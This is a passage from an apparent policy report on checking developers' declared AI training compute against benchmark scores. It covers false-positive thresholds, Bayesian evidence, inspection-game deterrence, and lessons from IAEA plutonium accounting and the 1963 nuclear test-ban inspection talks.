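A mistaken flag does less harm if it leads only to a request for documents. Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical records, including the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues point out that Article 91 lets the Commission demand such information. Developers will therefore have done most of the work of answering before any flag, and the Commission can ask in private.

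Suppose a request costs a tenth as much as a full investigation and uncovers half of the tenfold understatements that are flagged. Each flag then prevents half as much harm at a tenth of the cost, which has the same effect on the formula as raising the cost ratio from 20 to 100. The best threshold drops from 28 times to 3 times. At that threshold, the regulator would write to about a quarter of honest developers and uncover 37% of tenfold understatements, compared with 28% if it investigated fully at a threshold of 28 times. The total expected cost would be about 13% lower.

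The assumption that documents uncover half of violations may be optimistic, because the developer writes the documents. Comparing chip-hours, parameters, tokens and energy exposes a careless lie but, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, not a consistent fraud. Cloud companies' records are harder to fake, since providers collect usage data for billing. But these records have gaps, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split its training among several providers, and some developers and cloud providers belong to the same company. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the data and submits it as proof of compliance. An honest company could then clear itself easily, and one that declined would at least have to explain why.

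Baker and colleagues list what a verifier can do when its findings stay ambiguous, from the mildest response to the most severe. It can first request clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides. It can then investigate one organisation or site by applying the usual checks more intensively. Next, it can use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting selected people read the developer's records directly. In extreme cases, it can demand that some computing clusters be switched off while it investigates. The parties can also impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

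Each step is more burdensome than the one before and should require stronger evidence. A residual alone could justify the first step but, given the shares of true flags above, could hardly justify demanding a shutdown.

### Adding independent evidence

O'Neill uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to combine earlier beliefs with what monitoring finds. It is simplest in terms of odds:

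odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if guilty / probability if innocent)

A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The 5% threshold flags 36.5% of tenfold understatements and 5% of honest declarations, so a flag multiplies the odds by 7.3. That makes them 7.3 to 99, or a probability of about 7%, as found earlier.

Using the residual itself is better than knowing only that it crossed a line. For a suspected tenfold understatement with residual r, the odds are multiplied by

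e^((r − 0.5) / 0.593)

At a residual of about 3 times, the multiplier is 1 and the score is no evidence either way. The multiplier rises to 2.3 at 10 times and 12.6 at 100 times. DeepSeek V3 has a residual of 36 times based on its declared compute, which gives a multiplier of about 6. Someone who had thought that 1% of such declarations were false by a factor of ten should have raised that to about 6% on seeing V3's scores, though public doubts in early 2025 went a good deal further.

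A second kind of evidence can greatly change the probability of a violation. At the rates Kimpson and colleagues reported for electricity analysis (96% detection, 1% false alarms), a positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by 96. If a flagged developer's data centre was supposed to be only serving customers, but its power use indicated training, the probability of a violation would rise from 7% to about 88%. The reported rates come from simulations in which nobody tried to hide training, so the real multiplier would be smaller. Evidence of innocence can lower the probability in the same way. If consistent chip and token records are four times as likely from an honest developer as from a dishonest one, they would bring V3's probability of a violation back down from 6% to about 1.5%.

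Multiplying is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the truth about the declaration. Scores on two benchmarks are not independent, because good training data raises both. Counting V3's residual twice would raise the probability to 26% without adding any information. Evidence from a different source adds much more. The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, are "largely independent" by design. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Each has to be evaded differently. Shell companies can hide a purchase of chips from financial investigators, but they can't hide the chips' heat from satellites. A determined state might still evade several methods at once,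 so finding nothing with any of them is weaker evidence of innocence than multiplication implies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 further candidate mechanisms, some aimed specifically at covert projects.

These other methods also have base-rate problems. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for small hidden clusters by their heavy, round-the-clock use of electricity. About 492,000 American commercial buildings use more than 50 kilowatts on average. In a national model of the building stock, only seven or eight of them have a load as steady as a cluster's. In a sample of real meters, the share was 0.8%, which would mean nearly 4,000 false positives nationwide. Parshall proposes sending inspectors. A visit to a warehouse is routine, and nobody treats it as an accusation. When clusters hide behind a larger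 customer's meter, many of the scenarios require about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as American workplace-safety officials already make.

The two methods could be useful together because each supplies information the other lacks. A high residual indicates which developer may have used more compute than it declared, and an unexplained electrical load indicates where the training may have taken place.

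### When the threat of detection deters

So far the base rate has been a fixed number, but developers decide whether to cheat partly based on their chance of being caught. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s using inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys a rule it has reason to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their uses in arms control, auditing and environmental monitoring.

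The basic condition is simple. In the version that Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies to arms control, a party obeys if

penalty × chance of detection > gain × chance of escaping detection

At the 5% threshold, a tenfold understatement has a 36% chance of detection, so the penalty must be at least 1.7 times the gain. At the 1% threshold it must be 5.6 times. The condition can also be turned round to find the highest threshold that still deters, if every flag on a guilty developer leads to proof:

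| Penalty relative to gain | Detection needed | Highest threshold that deters a tenfold understatement | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10 times | 10% |
| 3 times | 25% | 33 times | 2% |
| 10 times | 9% | 107 times | 0.4% |

Heavy penalties may not deter cheating well enough for a regulator to spare nearly all honest developers, because the gain from leading the AI industry could be larger than any fine and proof will often fail. If investigators can prove only half of the cases they open, the penalty needed at the 5% threshold rises from 1.7 to 4.5 times the gain. False positives also weaken deterrence, because a developer that obeys the rule may still be flagged. Avenhaus adds their expected cost to the right-hand side of the condition. The effect is small at a 5% false-positive rate unless a false flag costs the honest developer much more than cheating would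 have earned.

Repeated checks make detection more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one yearly audit and a 69% chance over three. By the same arithmetic, a developer that understated the training compute of three models tenfold would have a 74% chance of being flagged at least once. The true figure is nearer 66%, because a developer's models tend to be similarly efficient, so an inefficient developer's models tend to all stay below the threshold.

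An inspector also has to be willing to keep inspecting. Avenhaus shows that if false alarms are possible and the inspector is free to decide each time whether to check, no stable outcome has everyone obeying. If everyone did obey, checks would produce only false alarms, the inspector would stop, and cheating would become worthwhile again. The inspector can solve this by committing in advance, credibly and publicly, to checking at a false-alarm rate just high enough to make obedience the better choice. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the same advantage from commitment when an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over time. Without commitment, larger fines may not increase obedience. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) recalls the "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty leads the inspector to check less often and leaves the rate of obedience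 unchanged.

Deterrence also makes each flag less likely to be true, which is O'Neill's main point. At a 1% base rate, with the best threshold for each spread, about 9% of flags are true when the spread is 0.77 and 18% when it is 0.43. But if the test with the narrower spread deters four-fifths of the cheats, the base rate falls to 0.2% and only about 4% of its flags are true. The regulator is still better off, so a low share of true flags does not prove that a system has failed.

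For treaties between states, when cheating is detected matters as much as how likely it is to be detected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between two powers. In its example, each power prefers a joint pause (worth 2.5) to a race (1.0), but would do best by advancing secretly with no response from the other (3.2). A 32% chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring that deters a calculating government gives little protection against a reckless one.

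Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. The structure matters more, especially the time limit. A finding counts only if the other side still has time to respond. In the example, that window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 after two years, as both sides' stocks of chips grow. A benchmark threshold of about 23 times would give a 32% chance of catching a tenfold understatement if the model were released within the window. But a state that secretly broke a pause would have no reason to release the model that soon, so the chance would be close to zero. Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If each side had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm that ended the pause, they would lose about a tenth of what they gain by cooperating.

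### Staying below a published line

The detection probabilities assume that a developer chooses an understatement without knowing whether it will be flagged. But a real developer can run the benchmarks before filing, and if it knows the baseline and the threshold, it can work out the smallest declaration that will not raise a flag. With an 18-times threshold, a developer of average efficiency could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and declare 6×10^24, well under the EU's line, without being flagged. A developer ten times as efficient as average could understate by less than a factor of two, so a published threshold gives the least efficient developers the most room to understate.

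This partly conflicts with the advice to commit in public. The regulator can publish the rule, the false-positive rate and the consequences, but keep the test questions secret. It can also ask for compute figures before the developer knows the scores. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit their resources, a few days to two weeks before training starts. A developer can forecast its scores from smaller models, but not exactly, so it would have to leave a margin for error.

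Random reviews close more of the gap. If the regulator reviews 10% of models whatever their scores, a developer whose model scores just under the threshold still faces a 10% chance of review. That chance deters undeclared training when the penalty exceeds nine times the gain, provided that the reviews detect any undeclared training that took place.

### A low threshold, a high one or a ranking

A threshold of around 3 times makes sense if a flag leads only to a private letter. It catches about three-quarters of cases in which a developer understates its compute tenfold, leaves developers less room to plan undeclared training that stays below it, and is suitable when a missed run could be catastrophic. However, a quarter of honest developers would also receive letters, and with so many replies to review, officials under pressure might treat them as a formality. Under a treaty, even a private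 letter may not be a minor step, because each request touches on military secrets.

A threshold of 30 times or more suits a regulator whose only response is a formal investigation or a public charge. It avoids flagging most innovators, and flags are rare enough for each to get proper attention. However, it catches at best about a quarter of tenfold understatements, and if the spread in capability at equal compute has fat tails, its flags are hardly more reliable than those of a lower threshold. Regulators may also mistake a flag for near-proof because flags are rare at a high threshold.

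The third option is to use residuals only to decide which models to examine first. A regulator that can review five of 50 models a year would take the five with the highest residuals. If violations are rare, those five would include about half of any models whose developers understated their compute tenfold, five times as many as a random five would. The regulator can rank models without an agreed threshold or an estimate of the base rate. Methods that improve every model equally don't change the ranking, so an outdated baseline does less damage when all the models are about the same age. A high rank also doesn't imply guilt, because some model always ranks first.

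The order of investigation should depend on the stakes as well as the residual. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends directing audits to where faults are likely, and Avenhaus notes that inspectors should concentrate where breaking the rule is most profitable. A model declared at 8×10^24 FLOP with a residual of 5 times should be investigated before one declared at 10^22 FLOP with a residual of 50 times, because the second would be far below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold even if the whole residual were hidden compute.

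Ranking has problems too. The regulator would spend the same effort in a year without violations as in a year with ten, and if most developers understated their compute at the same time, none would stand out. The most efficient companies would also top the list every year, though the regulator could ease that burden on them by adjusting for each company's efficiency once it had confirmed it. Legal action would still require a standard of proof, and the regulator would have to meet it with chip records, power data and witnesses, because a residual within the range of honest models cannot.

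## Alarm thresholds in nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors have long had to look for rare violations in imprecise data. At plants that process plutonium, they compare the operator's records with measurements and investigate any gap too large for measurement error to explain. This works fairly well at small plants. At the largest, ordinary measurement error is many times the amount needed for a bomb, so inspectors have added cameras, seals and other checks that don't depend on this comparison. Governments could use statistics to estimate how often a given alarm rule would be wrong, but how much error to accept was a political decision, most visibly in the talks on banning nuclear tests.

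### A plutonium account

The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as the gap between what a plant should contain according to its records and what measurement finds there:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in a store of intact fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. It is rarely zero in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, because the material moves as liquid and powder and every measurement has some error. The standard deviation of the combined errors is written σMUF. In a test of declared compute, its equivalent is the spread in capability among models trained with equal compute.

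Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that both values should be about one-eighth as large.

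In the 1970s, an IAEA advisory group recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The group offered these numbers as provisional planning guidelines, and the IAEA never made them binding. The IAEA's current glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability, kept low to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors have to investigate.

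The IAEA expects an error of 1% when a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium account. A former plant at Karlsruhe, Germany, is a simple example, with an output of about 300 kg of plutonium a year according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009). This example assumes one balance a year and errors that follow a bell curve.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
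| σMUF | 1% × 300 kg | 3 kg |
| Alarm level for 5% false alarms | 1.645 × 3 kg | 4.9 kg |
| Margin if 8 kg is missing | 8 − 4.9 | 3.1 kg |
| Margin in standard deviations | 3.1 / 3 | 1.02 |
| Chance of detecting the loss | | 85% |

Karlsruhe would have fallen a little short of the 1970s goal. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm level rises to 7 kg and the chance of detection drops to 63%.

### When ordinary error exceeds a bomb's worth

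Measurement errors at these plants are roughly a fixed percentage of the amount measured, so they grow with the plant while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. The IAEA once used a formula for the smallest loss that an account could reliably reveal:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645. An alarm set 1.645 standard deviations above zero has a 5% false alarm rate, and a loss another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm has a 95% chance of detection. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman reports that, with an error of 1% and one balance a year, the smallest loss detectable at those rates was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

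The next table repeats the Karlsruhe calculation for larger plants. Rokkasho's throughput comes from Miller's result. The throughput for Tokai, Japan's older plant, is based on an assumed 100 tonnes a year of fuel containing 1% plutonium.

| Plant | Plutonium per year | σMUF | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 85% | 10 kg |
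| Tokai | 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 20% | 33 kg |
| Rokkasho, as planned | 7,500 kg | 75 kg | 6% | 246 kg |

At Rokkasho, the chance of an alarm would be 5% with nothing missing and 6% with enough material missing for a bomb. Meeting the detection goal by measurement alone would require cutting the measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

By the same formula, a regulator using benchmark scores could reliably catch only large understatements of compute. With a spread of 0.77 orders of magnitude, the smallest understatement it could catch 95% of the time, at a 5% false alarm rate, is 3.29 × 0.77 = 2.53 orders of magnitude, or about 340-fold. With Epoch AI's narrower spread of 0.43, it is about 26-fold. A tenfold understatement is 1.3 standard deviations at the wider spread, compared with 2.7 for a significant quantity at Karlsruhe and 0.8 for one at Tokai. If the spread among the largest models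 is really 1.30, a tenfold understatement is also about 0.8 standard deviations, and so no easier to detect than a significant quantity at Tokai.

The IAEA found that it couldn't meet its goal at large plants, so it adopted a looser one based on what measurements could achieve. It then dropped the term for this looser goal from its 1991 criteria. Lyman acknowledges that some people saw the removal as a move toward stricter standards, but suspects it also hid how poorly the accounts performed. A compute regulator could avoid that suspicion by publishing its detection probability, even when it is embarrassingly low.

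### Checks added at large plants

One remedy is to close the account more often. Suppose Rokkasho did so every month, and the monthly errors were independent and each 1% of that month's 620 kg. An 8 kg loss in a single month would then have a 36% chance of raising an alarm. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the yearly false-alarm rate at 5% would reduce the chance of catching the loss to 9%.

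Frequent balances are most useful against a sudden theft. They help less when a state removes small amounts over many months, because some errors don't average out. If an operator has calibrated a tank wrongly, every measurement in it will be off in the same direction. Repeated tests of one developer's models also share a developer effect that doesn't average out.

The IAEA's own design guidance for reprocessing plants doesn't rely on ever more measurement. It notes that checking a large plant as thoroughly as a small one, by measurement alone, "would require huge resources", and IAEA inspectors therefore combine the account with other methods:

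- Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened or moved material that inspectors have already measured.
- Sensors follow the level of liquid in the tanks, so that inspectors can compare the plant's activity with what the operator declared.
- Inspectors arrive at random times with little notice.
- An on-site laboratory analyses samples quickly.

Adding these methods took a long time. Ehinger and Johnson describe how more than 50 experts worked out recommendations for plants of Rokkasho's size between 1988 and 1992. Researchers began to study near-real-time accounting at Tokai in 1978, but inspectors didn't use it there until 1991. One obstacle was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors. Tokai's builders had also given safeguards little priority, and some of the early equipment that inspectors tried to add later was unusable.

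At Rokkasho, the IAEA was involved earlier and helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks. Testing showed that metal sheaths around the measuring tubes in the main input tank trapped air and distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great expense. If no one had noticed the fault, it would have biased the plant's most important measurement from the first day.

### Discrepancies that took years to explain

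An alarm is useful only if someone can find out what caused it, and Lyman's cases suggest that finding the cause was often harder than raising the alarm. At a fuel factory in Tokai, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the powder in place only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and recover the powder, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

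In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that the nearby reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than its suppliers had supposedly shipped. A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg and attributed the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, material accounting did reveal a real loss, though not a theft. A broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the accounting staff noticed the discrepancy in March 2005, before any safety instrument had alerted anyone. The leak had started about eight months earlier, and finding it took another month.

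An innocent explanation for missing nuclear material can take years to establish, even when the material is still in the facility. A regulator that flags a model would therefore need a deadline for the developer's explanation and a rule for cases still unresolved after it. Otherwise, a case could stay open until the model was obsolete, which would leave an honest developer under suspicion and let a dishonest one avoid a finding.

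### Earthquakes and the test ban

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts concluded that a large enough network of monitoring posts could identify at least 90% of seismic events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reports that this left between 20 and 100 continental earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from an explosion of about that size. Smaller explosions were even harder to identify.

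The only way to settle such a case was to send inspectors to the site, and the two governments couldn't agree on how often. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* traces the offers:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| November 1961 | | None, because inspectors would be "NATO spies" |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American number had a technical basis. In January 1963, a Soviet negotiator complained that the United States still tied its quota to the number of unidentified seismic events, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. But the American delegate at the Geneva disarmament conference (ENDC) presented seven as "a forward move to meet the Soviet position", which suggests that the number was also a concession.

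Neither quota would have guaranteed much. Suppose that the Soviet Union had 50 ambiguous events a year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |

When the IAEA checks stores of containers, by contrast, it first chooses a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90% and then uses a formula to calculate how many containers to check. If 100 containers hold 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief has to empty four to get a significant quantity, and checking 44 at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the emptied ones. For one secret test among 50 events, the same formula gives 45 inspections for a 90% chance of detection and 10 for a 20% chance. Neither government was asking for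 as many as 10 in 1963. Both relied on a modest risk of exposure to deter cheating, and they disagreed about how much foreign access that risk justified.

In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, President Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested a compromise based on where Soviet earthquakes happened. About three-quarters of them were in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed 15 inspections over five years for the whole country and another 10 for the Kuriles alone, with yearly limits on each. The Soviet government could have kept its figure of three a year for the country as a whole, while the United States got an average of five. A compute agreement could likewise allow more reviews where they would reveal little secret information, for example reviews of models whose parameters are already public.

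The proposal did not rescue a complete ban. The treaty that the governments signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only category that needed on-site inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* had argued in March that the difference between seven and three inspections "cannot have a qualitative significance for either ...". But a 1973 Senate entry in the Congressional Record notes that other questions about inspections were also unresolved, and that underground tests were still not banned ten years later.

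Both numbers were political choices, and opponents of a ban also used technical doubts politically, as Daley shows. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents emphasised the assumptions that made this look easiest, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to build the cavity in secret. The two sides in a dispute over compute limits could argue about sandbagging and secret teacher models in the same way, since both are possible and nobody knows how often developers would get away with them. If governments could not agree, they might exempt the cases that are hardest to verify, as they did in 1963, and limit only training at sites large enough for satellites to detect.

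The error rates for plutonium accounts were also a choice. Lyman argues that the goals set in the 1970s have been too lax since the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which people accepted more false alarms at airports in return for security. His argument is about how much harm a missed theft would do, so better measurements can't settle it.

### What carries over to training compute

The statistical problem is much the same for plutonium and compute. Honest accounts vary, violations are probably rare, and an investigation is expensive and may expose secrets. The cost formula and inspection games used for compute therefore also apply to plutonium.

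The methods of concealment are also similar. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) for removing material in the hope that normal error will hide the loss. A developer of average efficiency does something similar if it understates its compute by slightly less than would trigger a flag. Plant operators can also adjust unverified entries, such as the amount of plutonium in waste, to bring MUF to a desired value. A developer could similarly use any freedom in how it counts compute.

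Accounting for plutonium is very different from inferring compute from benchmark scores. Plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, remain inside or decay at a known rate, so an accurate account must balance. No such law connects compute with benchmark scores. One standard deviation is about 1% of throughput in a plutonium account but a factor of 5.9 in compute inferred from scores. When the account at Tokai didn't balance, workers could open the equipment and recover the powder. A training run leaves no material to measure, only the model and whatever records the developer kept.

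Nuclear inspectors can also check independently how large their errors are. They calibrate instruments against reference materials of certified composition, and the IAEA has compared its own measurements with operators' over many inspections. These comparisons can reveal recurring errors. At Tokai, differences between the plutonium shipped and received followed a pattern for each type of reactor, so the IAEA relied on data from the fuel's manufacturer and the reprocessing plant instead of the reactor operator's calculations. A regulator could remove developer effects in a similar way, but only with compute figures that don't come from the developer.

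A good plutonium reference sample stays useful because plutonium's physical properties don't change from year to year, but the baseline for language models can move by about one full spread in a year. The regulator would therefore have to keep replacing its reference models, and at present nearly all the compute figures it could use are developers' own reports or outsiders' estimates.

Joint trials could provide better reference data before governments agree on a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive test ban. He warns that AI is moving too fast for such a long process and recommends short test cycles, which could begin as separate national exercises. For benchmark scores, each cycle would need newly trained models, with someone other than the developer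 measuring their training compute.
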